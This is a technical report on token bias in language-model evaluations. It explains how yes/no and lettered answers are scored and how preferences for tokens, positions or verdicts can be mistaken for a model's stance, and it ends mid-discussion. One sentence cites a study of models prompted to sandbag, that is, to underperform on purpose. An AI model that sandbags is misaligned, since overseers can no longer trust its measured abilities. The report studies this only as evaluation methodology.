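# Token bias in prompted evaluations of language models: when a preference for "Yes", "No" or "A" looks like an answer

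## How an answer is read off a language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Researchers ask models closed questions, with "yes" and "no" or a few lettered options as the permitted answers, and record the chosen word or letter as the model's knowledge, opinion or preference. A known source of error in this method is that models favour some words and letters over others, whatever the question is about. This report calls that tendency token preference, though the technical literature calls it token bias.

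Suppose a model reads a moral dilemma in which someone could break a rule for the greater good. It answers "No" when asked "Do you approve?" and, in a fresh session with the same story, also answers "No" when asked "Do you oppose?". The first answer suggests that the model rejects the action and the second that it accepts it, so neither alone shows the model's stance, meaning its judgment on the subject matter. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a systematic yes–no bias of this kind in several models. People given the same dilemmas do not show this bias, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

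A language model can output a word for reasons unrelated to the question. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the model computes before it outputs any word.

### Tokens, probabilities and log-odds

Models process text in tokens. A token is often a word or part of a word, and "Yes", "No" and "A" usually take one token each. Given a text, the prompt, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real number. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

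P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with a logit of 1.0 for "Yes" and 2.0 for "No". Then exp(1.0) is 2.72 and exp(2.0) is 7.39, which sum to 10.11. "No" has a probability of 7.39/10.11, or 0.73, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.27.

The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is their log-odds. In the example that is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1.0, which equals the difference between the two logits. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds of two answers depend only on their own logits. Log-odds of zero mean that both answers are equally likely. Log-odds also suit comparisons better than probabilities do. Adding one to the logit of "No" moves its probability from 0.50 to 0.73 if the model was evenly split, but only from 0.95 to 0.98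 if "No" was already far ahead.

To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and repeats. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A setting called temperature allows behavior between the two. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the logits in the example become 2.0 and 4.0, and the probability of "No" rises from 0.73 to 0.88; at 2 it falls to 0.62. Near zero the most probable token gets nearly all the probability, and programs treat a setting of 0 as greedy decoding.

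Temperature never changes which answer is most likely, but it does change how often the model writes each answer. In a hundred runs at temperature 1, the example model would write "Yes" about 27 times, while at temperature 0 it would write "No" every time, and the results wouldn't show that "Yes" had any probability.

### Two standard prompts

The yes/no prompt gives the material, asks a question and restricts the reply. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a form close to this one:

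```
[story]
Do you approve of [action]? Answer only with yes or no.
```

The multiple-choice prompt lists the options, gives each a label and stops in mid-air:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of the air?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer:
```

A text that ends with "Answer:" most plausibly continues with one of the letters, so the evaluator can expect the model's choice in the next token. Other endings also work, such as the open parenthesis in one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, where the obvious continuation is "P" or "N" (for a positive or a negative review).

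To answer a lettered prompt, a model has to choose an option and then map it to its label. The cloze format avoids the second step by leaving the options out of the prompt. The evaluator instead compares how probable each full answer text is as a continuation. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, found that cloze prompts gave the more useful signal for small models early in training, while lettered prompts became competitive as models grew.

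### Two ways of scoring

In first-token scoring, the evaluator runs the prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and looks up the probability of each permitted answer as the next token. These probabilities rarely add up to one, because some probability goes to other continuations, such as a line break or the word "The". The evaluator therefore renormalises them by dividing each by their total. If the permitted answers "A" and "B" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the recorded result is 0.75 and 0.25. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe this method as the de facto standard for putting survey questions to models.

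Renormalising keeps the log-odds between the answers (here ln 3, about 1.1) but discards their total raw probability. Raw values of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 0.75 and 0.25, but a model with those values would almost never begin a reply with either letter, and its actual replies might indicate a different option.

The evaluator must also decide which token counts as each answer letter. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front of it is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared scoring with and without the space on 15 models. On MMLU, a widely used test with questions from 57 fields, using the token with the space gave higher accuracy for every model, by between 0.1 and 2.5 percentage points, and moved first place from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, another multiple-choice test, it raised Qwen's accuracy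 by over 11%.

Some evaluators instead add up the probabilities of each option's variants. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) does so and notes that an option with two variants at 0.25 each then beats an option with a single variant at 0.40, even though greedy decoding would have produced the latter.

First-token scoring needs access to token probabilities, which commercial providers limit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see only the five most probable tokens for OpenAI's models. If an answer letter was missing, they gave it either the lowest probability listed or all the remaining probability, whichever was smaller. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses the top 20 tokens and records a uniform distribution if they include no usable letter, so a missing measurement looks the same in the data as an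 evenly divided model. Some models return no probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, lists Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 among them. Users in the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message that OpenAI's interface returned when they requested probabilities from reasoning models.

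The alternative is to let the model write a reply and read the answer from the text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, used letter probabilities for the open models and the first token generated at temperature 0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave them no probabilities. A single reply at temperature 0 carries less information than probabilities do, because a model that slightly prefers "B" gives the same letter as one that is certain of it. Repeating the question at a higher temperature recovers some of that information. Huang asked each question up to eight times at temperature 1, so the share of "yes" replies estimates the probability of "yes".

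When a model answers in generated text, evaluators need a rule for finding the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid letter, and otherwise searches the lines from the end for a letter standing alone. Such rules can fail badly because of trivial formatting. When Huang used "+" and "-" as labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a backslash before the sign, a convention in a common markup language. A strict rule could extract only 12.0% of its answers, compared with 97.5% for a rule that ignored the backslash.

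### Kinds of model, and examples in the prompt

How well either method works depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. It has no particular tendency to follow instructions, so the "Answer:" cue matters a lot for it. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and usually also on people's preferences between competing replies. Such a model will mostly follow the instruction "Answer only with yes or no".

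A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so its first token begins the reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* therefore warns that first-token probabilities do not measure such a model's final answer.

A single model can now fall under either of these last two kinds, depending on a setting. OpenAI, for example, lets users of GPT-6.1 Terra choose a reasoning effort from "none" to "max". But a model may write no reasoning even when the setting allows it. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls. An evaluation that reports "reasoning on" may therefore have measured immediate answers.

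A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it, often five, each with its "Answer:" line filled in. Jurafsky and Martin note that the examples seem to teach the task and the form of the answer more than its content, and even examples with wrong answers can improve results. Qian and colleagues found five examples consistently useful for base models. But examples can also change a model's bias towards particular letters. Zheng and colleagues observed that the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model was biased against the letter C in zero-shot prompts and towards it after five examples.

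Together, these choices can change how models rank. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian base models, which differed only in their training texts, under two setups. Both used five examples, but one combined cloze prompts with plain accuracy, and the other combined lettered prompts with the probability of the correct answer. The setups also averaged the scores differently. The second ranking largely reversed the first, with a rank correlation of −0.6. Since several things changed at once, the reversal can't be attributed to the prompt format in particular, but a developer would have chosen different training data depending on which ranking they used.

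### Why evaluators ask closed questions

Closed questions are easy to score in large numbers. First-token scoring takes one pass through the model per question and no human reader, and even generated answers are only a word long. Huang's study of twenty dilemmas used 1.35 million calls. With free-text answers, a person or a second model has to decide which choice each reply expresses. *Mind the Gap* acknowledges that using a second model to extract the choice can give better results, but objects that this takes a lot of computation and that different second models can disagree.

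A fixed answer format also makes results easier to compare, because the same letters can serve for every model and the same questionnaire for models and people. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave two chatbots the exact wording, options and rating scales that human participants had received. The study kept this format for its main analysis, despite the known risk that models may favour certain positions and labels, because any change would have weakened the comparison with people. That choice is reasonable only if the format affects both groups alike, which is apparently not the case for the yes–no bias.

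### Questions with and without a reference answer

The harm a token preference does depends on whether the question has a reference answer, a correct option fixed in advance, as MMLU questions do. A model biased toward "A" will gain some points where "A" is correct and lose others where it is not, and the evaluator can detect this by moving the correct answers around. Zheng and colleagues did so with the same LLaMA model, which scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was placed at A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was placed at D. The model's knowledge of the subjects did not change, so the 27-point gap between the highest and lowest scores comes from the order of the options.

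Questions about opinions, values and preferences have no answer key, and questions about a model's own internal states usually don't either, so token bias can't show up as a drop in accuracy. Survey studies also often measure the probabilities themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that knowledge tests use the model's most likely answer, while survey studies record the probability of each answer and compare those probabilities with the shares in a human population. A bias toward one letter therefore directly changes the result. When they gave models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the order of "male" and "female" alone could determine whether GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, seemed to represent a mostly male or a mostly female population. Either result would have looked like a finding about the model's training data.

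The same mistake can occur in studies of models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work that had compared models' moral choices with people's. They found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change the models' responses, and concluded that the earlier claims about those models' moral judgments were untenable.

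## What a token preference is and what it is not

A token preference is a tendency to produce a particular answer token whatever that token stands for. On a question with two options, x and y, an evaluator can measure it by printing the question twice. The options stay in place, and only the labels change:

```
Version 1      Version 2
A. x           B. x
B. y           A. y
```

The evaluator takes the log-odds of "A" over "B" in each version. In version 1, anything that favours option x or the top line adds to the log-odds of "A". In version 2, "A" stands for y on the bottom line, so the same effects subtract the same amount. They cancel in the average of the two values, which leaves only the preference for the letter. If the log-odds are 1.5 in version 1 and −0.5 in version 2, the token preference for "A" is 0.5. Half the difference between the two values, 1.0, is the combined advantage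 of x's content and its place at the top.

A flip pair is two versions of a question that pose the same decision but swap which answer token stands for which side. Calculating a token preference from a flip pair assumes that the influences of the token and the content add up in log-odds, and that the unusual order "B, A" doesn't itself change the answer. One pair covers only one question, whereas a model's general token preference is the average over many.

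The definition of a token preference does not specify its cause. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of what models know about teaching, describes token-level bias as favouring a token because it is common overall. For example, "A" might be more frequent in English than "D". Frequency is one possible cause, but a model that favours "D" for some other reason also has a token preference.

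### Effects that look the same in the answers

A preference for a letter is easy to confuse with a preference for a position, because a standard prompt always lists A first and D last. In *PageRecall* (2026), which tests question answering from scientific papers, the system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance. D was always the last option, so the result fits a preference for the letter and a preference for the last position equally well.

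The second possibility is a position preference, a tendency to choose the option in a particular place, whatever its label or content. Selection bias is the neutral term for an observed tendency to choose certain labelled options when it isn't clear which of the two preferences is at work. All of these differ from stance, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

Answers to yes/no questions can also be affected by verdict attachment, a tendency to agree with the proposition in the question, whichever token expresses agreement. A model with this tendency would agree that an act was right and also agree that it was wrong, even if it had to answer "1" instead of "Yes". Researchers measure it by asking opposite questions.

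A model may also lean towards whichever side the question names. "Was the act wrong?" contains "wrong" but not "right", which alone could make "wrong" the more likely judgment. Here, attraction to the named term and verdict attachment both favour "Yes". They favour different answers in "Is it false that the act was wrong?", where affirming means that the act was right, but the named term is still "wrong".

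In survey research, acquiescence is people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. The usual explanations are that people want to be courteous to the interviewer and that agreeing takes little effort. A model that answers "Yes" to both a statement and its opposite behaves like an acquiescent person, but the cause could be a preference for the token "Yes", and neither explanation applies to that. Acquiescence also can't explain why a model answers "No" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", since an acquiescent person would answer "Yes" to both.

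For each effect there is a change of prompt that shifts it relative to the others:

| Effect | Change of prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token preference | Exchange the answer tokens and leave their meanings in place | "1 = yes, 2 = no" becomes "2 = yes, 1 = no" |
| Position preference | Move each option together with its label | "A. x, B. y" becomes "B. y, A. x" |
| Verdict attachment | Reverse the proposition but keep the term | "Is it true that the act was wrong?" becomes "Is it false that the act was wrong?" |
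| Attraction to a named term | Name the other side but keep what "yes" means | "Is it true that the act was right?" becomes "Is it false that the act was wrong?" |
| Acquiescence | Remove the person who holds the view | "I think the act was wrong. Do you agree?" becomes "Was the act wrong?" |
| Stance | Change the facts of the case | A harmless lie becomes a lie that ruins someone |

The changes for verdict attachment and named terms need neutral codes as answers, with each code meaning "yes" half the time. Otherwise, a model that favours the word "Yes" gives the same replies as one that favours affirming. Questions with "Is it false that" are harder to understand, so a weak model may simply make more mistakes on them.

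Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, examined several of these possibilities in one model. They asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 whether snippets of film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It classified all the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones. People tend to favour positive words and recently seen options, so the model could have learned either preference from human text.

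When the researchers swapped the contents of the two options, the model favoured "(B) Negative", which ruled out a preference for the word "Positive". The model might still have preferred whichever option came last, so they printed the (B) line above the (A) line. The model still favoured (B), so the letter was the only thing the favoured options had in common. With "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative" as options, accuracy was 75% on positive snippets and 96% on negative ones. Putting (B) first also made the model less confident in general, so an evaluator can't assume that an unusual order has no effect of its own.

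### Zheng and colleagues: the case for the letter

Zheng and colleagues studied the same question on a much larger scale, testing 20 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, with five options per question). The models were gpt-3.5-turbo and open models from the Llama, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families. These models are now outdated, and their results don't describe current ones. The experiments still matter because later researchers adopted the paper's terms and dispute its conclusion.

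To show that selection bias existed, the researchers drew 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was correct 250 times. An unbiased model should choose each letter about a quarter of the time. llama-30B chose A for 34.6% of the questions, B for 27.3%, C for 22.3% and D for 15.8%. gpt-3.5-turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%, and D least often, at 19.6%.

Biases of this size can reverse a ranking. Moving every correct MMLU answer to A raised llama-30B to 68.2% and lowered gpt-3.5-turbo from 67.2% to 65.3%. In the original order, gpt-3.5-turbo led by 14 points. The preferred letter varied between models. An instruction-tuned Falcon model with 40 billion parameters scored 38.3% with the correct answers at A and 69.1% with them at D.

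Zheng and colleagues measured the bias as the standard deviation of recall across the answer letters. The recall for A is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is A. The standard deviation is zero when the model is equally accurate for every letter, and it grows as the model favours some letters more. Counting how often a model chooses each letter would be simpler, but the counts also depend on how often each letter is correct.

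These measurements don't distinguish a preference for an option's letter from a preference for its position. To separate the two, the researchers used two ablations, experiments that remove one possible cause and check whether the effect remains.

One ablation randomly reshuffled the option letters each time, so the labels might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. If the model favoured a position, the letter there would vary, and recall should even out across the letters. If it favoured particular letters, the differences in recall should remain.

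In the other, they removed the letters, so the prompt listed the options without labels and gpt-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option in full. The options still had positions, so a position preference should survive this change, but a preference for a letter can't.

The results for gpt-3.5-turbo, in percentage points of spread and percent accuracy, were:

| Labels | MMLU spread | MMLU accuracy | ARC spread | ARC accuracy |
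|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D (default) | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling hardly changed the spread, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Together, these results are good evidence that this model prefers certain letters rather than certain positions. Zheng and colleagues concluded more generally that token bias, their name for token preference, is a primary cause of selection bias, and that position bias exists but is irregular.

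The general conclusion is weaker than the result for gpt-3.5-turbo, partly because removing the letters also changes how the model answers. For the open models, the researchers switched from comparing the probabilities of the letters to comparing the likelihood of each option's full text, adjusted for length, and took the highest value. A smaller spread could therefore come from the missing letters or from the new scoring method. The new method also made the task harder for some models. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on ARC fell from 51.3% to 27.8%, which is close to guessing, so we can't learn much from that result about how the model normally chooses.

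Removing the option letters did not always reduce the spread. The spread of llama-2-13B rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC, and the spread of llama-2-70B rose slightly on both. Both models' spreads fell on CommonsenseQA. Zheng and colleagues suggest that letter and position preferences may have partly cancelled each other in these models, so that removing the letters exposed the position preference. llama-30B, whose choices clearly illustrate the bias, kept most of its spread on MMLU without letters (7.0, down from 8.5), and its spread on ARC rose from 4.6 to 5.3. Its preference for A may therefore have been largely a preference for the first option listed.

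A related pattern appears when models write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Writing questions is a different task, but the result fits the idea that letters can reduce a position preference.

### The case for position

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attributed models' preference for certain options to their position in the list. They reordered the options for GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. Accuracy under the best and worst orders differed by about 13 to 75 percentage points. On a set of logic puzzles where GPT-4 normally scored 92.3%, the worst orders lowered its score by 8.1 points and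 the best raised it by 5.0.

These gaps are much larger than the ones Zheng and colleagues found because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used the correct answers to choose the best and worst order for each question separately. The gap therefore includes every question on which some order changes the result, even if the model has no consistent preference. They suggest that order matters when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options, and that the position of those options then determines which one it chooses.

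Their design can't show that position is responsible. The options were always lettered in order from A, so moving an option also changed its letter. For instance, they found that in five-option questions GPT-4 leaned most strongly towards its first choice when that choice was at A and its second choice was at E. The cause could be the first and last positions or the letters A and E. Zheng and colleagues made the same objection.

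Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, did vary the two separately. They tested six models on six benchmarks, asking each question in a normal version and a changed one. To test sensitivity to letters, they kept the options in place and reversed the labels, so that the top option became D. To test sensitivity to order, they reversed the whole list, with each option keeping its label. For a question with three options, the versions look like this:

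```
Normal       Letters reversed    Order reversed
A. x         C. x                C. z
B. y         B. y                B. y
C. z         A. z                A. x
```

They then counted how often the model chose a different option in the changed version. For the three commercial models (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5), reversing the order changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its MMLU answers when the order changed and 24.2% when the letters did. The three Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

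This need not contradict the finding that gpt-3.5-turbo's bias came from letters, because the studies used different releases of the model and measured different things. Wei and colleagues counted changed answers, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured a consistent preference. Suppose that reversing the order changes 30 answers out of 100, with 15 moving to the option that is now higher up and 15 to the one now lower down. The order matters, but the model has no overall preference for either position. If reversing the letters changes only 20 answers, but all of them towards C, the model has a clear token preference even though fewer answers changed.

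Ok, Park and Lee (2026) make this distinction exact in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. When every option appears equally often in every place across a set of orderings, the unevenness of a model's choices across letters equals the share of questions on which its answer changes at all, multiplied by how unevenly those changing answers fall on the letters. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the share of changing answers fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95) and was higher where the model's two leading options were close in probability. A high rate of changes is therefore mostly a sign of uncertainty, and the 17 of 18 comparisons are weak evidence for a position preference in the sense defined above. But Ok and colleagues note that A always stays at the top in these orderings, so a letter preference in their data is also a position preference.

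Evidence from newer models suggests a larger role for position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the answer options from an examination for Ukrainian judges but hid the questions, so that bias had more influence on the choice. The options were labelled with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose the first option, whatever the labels (9.2%, 9.8% and 9.0% of cases, respectively). It chose the last option in 31.0% to 47.7% of cases, depending on the labels. Ovcharov concludes, contrary to Zheng and colleagues, that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second".

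Zheng and colleagues had earlier made a similar observation but interpreted it the opposite way. When they replaced A/B/C/D with a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or letters in parentheses, the spread didn't fall much, and they counted this as support for token bias. By the definition at the start of this section, Ovcharov's interpretation is more accurate, since an aversion that persists after every token is replaced can't be an aversion to one token. It could still be an aversion to the first label in a series, such as "A" or "1". Ruling that out would require shuffling the labels, because all three series ran in their usual order.

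In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) ran a newer version of the removal experiment. They replaced the option letters with dashes, had 13 open models write out the chosen answer, and matched the text to the nearest option. Across the benchmarks, the variance of accuracy between positions of the correct answer fell to about a third, with little loss of accuracy. This makes removing letters more practical than Zheng and colleagues had thought, but it doesn't settle the cause, because the labels and the form of the answer changed together. In most tests, the correct answers in the solved examples also moved to the same position as the correct answer in the question, so some models may have copied a pattern from the examples.

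Many recent studies can't help settle the dispute because their designs don't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to MMLU questions at A, B, C and D in turn. When the models answered immediately and saw no examples, accuracy varied by 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and by 8.1 points for DeepSeek V4. They call this position bias, though a letter preference would produce the same figures. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a study of models instructed to underperform, states that its design can't separate the two.

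The available evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether the letter or its place causes the preference. The letter was the main cause in gpt-3.5-turbo and in Papadatos and Freedman's Llama 2 judge, while place seems to matter more in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Finding the cause in a particular model requires varying letter and place separately.

### Hard cases

Evaluators often use a model as a judge that reads two responses, labelled "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and names the better one. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-4 favoured "Assistant 1", and point out that it may have done so because of the number or because that response came first. An evaluator can test this by printing Assistant 2's response first and keeping the names unchanged. If the judge now favours Assistant 2, the cause is position.

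If the judge still favours Assistant 1, it may have a tendency to output "1", which is a token preference. But it may also rate a response more highly when it reads it under the name "Assistant 1", perhaps because "number one" suggests quality. This is not a token preference, because it concerns what the judge reads rather than the token it produces. To tell the two apart, an evaluator can keep the names but ask the judge to copy the first few words of the better response, so that it never has to output "1". If the judge continues to favour Assistant 1, the cause is the name it reads.

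A yes/no prompt raises a similar problem. The instruction "Answer only with yes or no" ends with "no". Suppose a model answers "No" both to "Do you approve?" and to "Do you oppose?". It may favour the token "No", favour the answer word that comes last in the prompt, or tend to reject any proposition, which is verdict attachment with the opposite sign.

Changing the instruction to "Answer only with no or yes" tests whether word order affects the answers. If the model now answers "Yes" to both questions, the order was responsible. If it keeps answering "No", the words can be replaced with codes, such as "1" for yes and "2" for no, and the questions repeated with the codes swapped. If the model still rejects both propositions under either assignment, it has a tendency to reject. If its answers to the two questions become consistent, the word "No" was the problem. The order in which the instruction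 lists the codes also has to vary, because otherwise the effect of order can't be separated from the effect of the codes.

### Surface form competition

A different problem, called surface form competition, arises in the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options. Different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may well give most of the probability to "Bathtub", which is a correct answer but isn't an option. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can score higher.

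In surface form competition, an answer loses probability to other good wordings of the same answer. This differs from token preference because the loss depends on how many such wordings there are. A model can have a token preference without this competition. It may put all its probability on "Yes" and "No" and still favour "No" whatever the question is. The two can also occur together. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA". "U.S. of A." loses probability to its synonyms and is also an unlikely string to begin with.

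Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from synonyms can affect a result. The most probability that synonyms could have taken is one minus the total probability of all permitted answers. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, competition can't have changed the winner. With "Whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "Puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10. "Puddle" would reach only 0.45 even if all of the remainder belonged to its synonyms.

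The same check works for yes/no questions. With "Yes" at 0.40 and "No" at 0.35, the remaining 0.25 could reverse the result if most of it went to other ways of saying no, such as "Nope" or "Not at all". The remainder is usually small if the prompt states the permitted answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, competition between wordings could have mattered in at most 5% of cases. Changing the prompt this way reduces competition, but a token preference can remain.

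### The wider use of "token bias"

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses "token bias" in a different sense, for reasoning that depends on familiar words in the problem. It defines a model as having a token bias if changing words in the task, without changing the task's logic, shifts the model's output in a predictable direction.

Their main example is the classic Linda problem from psychology. People read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. Jiang and colleagues gave models a solved example of this problem, followed by a new problem of the same type. When they changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the example and reworded it without changing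 the logic, the models solved fewer of the new problems. GPT-4 and Claude also did worse on a puzzle about racing twenty-five horses when it used bunnies or other animals instead.

The nine models in the main experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models reason. The effect also concerns words in the prompt, whereas a token preference concerns the word the model produces. A model could depend heavily on the name "Linda" and have no preference between "(a)" and "(b)". A constant preference for "(a)" would be present whether the name in the example was "Linda" or "Bob", so it couldn't by itself explain the difference between the two cases.

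## Why one answer cannot show which preference produced it

When a model answers "No" to "Do you approve?", it may disapprove of the act, favour the word "No", or tend to reject whatever it is asked. The answer alone doesn't show which of these is the case. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A model's answer depends on its stance and on other influences, such as token preference, position preference and verdict attachment.
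2. In a single question, all of them act on the same token.
3. Different combinations of stance and other influences can therefore produce the same answer.
4. So the answer alone does not identify the stance.

### Do the premises hold?

Other influences clearly affect current models' answers. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave up to 105 short moral stories to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in six languages. Each question had two opposite wordings, such as whether the act was wrong and whether it was right. Every model favoured "no" in all six languages. On average, support for a judgment was 22 percentage points lower when the question named that judgment than when it named the opposite.

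Huang found the same kind of influence in English moral dilemmas. Of 276 estimates of individual influences, 139 had confidence intervals that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 model configurations still had at least one influence of noticeable size. The other three may be nearly free of these influences, in which case their answers would follow their stance. But an evaluator who has asked only one question can't know whether the model is one of those three.

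The second premise follows from the format. As Huang points out, "Yes" is at once a word, an affirmation of the proposition and an option with a position in the prompt. The premise fails only for a model that doesn't have to pick an answer token. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, JEV, which returns a probability instead of text and so has no answer word to favour.

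Dong and colleagues also found two models that gave similar answers for different reasons. They asked models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was wise. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions, but Qwen3.5-27B answered "Yes" to only 18% and Mistral-Small-24B to 19%. Both models therefore seemed reluctant to recommend tools.

The researchers then reversed the question, for instance by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. A model that is cautious about tools should mostly answer "Yes" to this version. Mistral-Small-24B answered "Yes" to at least 75% of the questions about whether the choice was unwise or a mistake. Qwen3.5-27B again mostly answered "No", so its apparent caution was a preference for "No". Answers to the original question alone could not have shown this difference.

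### An example in log-odds

The pull on a token is the combined effect that everything other than stance has on its log-odds. In the simplest model, stance and pull add up. Suppose a model slightly approves of an act, with a stance of +0.5, and has a pull of −1.5 on "yes". Approval counts in favour of "yes" in one question and against it in the other:

```
"Do you approve?"   log-odds of "yes" =  0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0   (27% yes)
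"Do you oppose?"    log-odds of "yes" = −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0   (12% yes)
```

An evaluator who asks only the first question will conclude that the model disapproves. Asking both questions lets the evaluator recover the stance and the pull. The stance is half the difference between the two log-odds, (−1.0 + 2.0)/2 = +0.5. The pull is half their sum, (−1.0 − 2.0)/2 = −1.5.

Many other combinations give the same answer to the first question:

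| Stance | Pull on "yes" | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.5 | 27% yes | 12% yes |
| −1.0 | 0 | 27% yes | 73% yes |
| −2.5 | +1.5 | 27% yes | 98% yes |

These models range from mild approval to strong disapproval, and only the second question distinguishes them.

A single answer can still narrow down the stance if the evaluator knows how strong the pull can be. If the pull never exceeds 1.5 in either direction, log-odds of −4.0 for "yes" mean the stance is between −5.5 and −2.5, so the model disapproves. With log-odds of −1.0, the stance could be anywhere from −2.5 to +0.5, so the model might approve or disapprove.

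The calculation has to use log-odds. In the first row of the table, the answers favour approval 27% of the time in one question and 88% in the other, an average of 57%. Without any pull, the model would favour approval 62% of the time in both. Averaging the percentages gives the right direction here but understates the stance.

### What the calculation assumes

The half-difference equals the stance only if the pull is the same in both questions. Suppose the pull on "yes" were −1.5 when the question contains "approve" but −0.5 when it contains "oppose". Both questions would then give log-odds of −1.0, and half the difference would be zero, although the model's stance is the same as before.

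The two questions must also be exact opposites. A model that considers an act tolerable but not good could sincerely answer "No" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". The calculation would then count its neutral view as a bias towards the word "No".

Evaluators sometimes estimate a model's token bias on one set of questions and subtract it from the answers to others. Zheng and colleagues do this for option letters with a method called PriDe. This correction assumes that the bias is the same for every question.

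An experiment in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives some indication of when this is realistic. Laubrock asked six base models and their further trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and told them either that 20% of the texts were AI-generated or that 80% were. Like a token preference, this information favours one answer whatever the text says. If influences add up, changing the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text.

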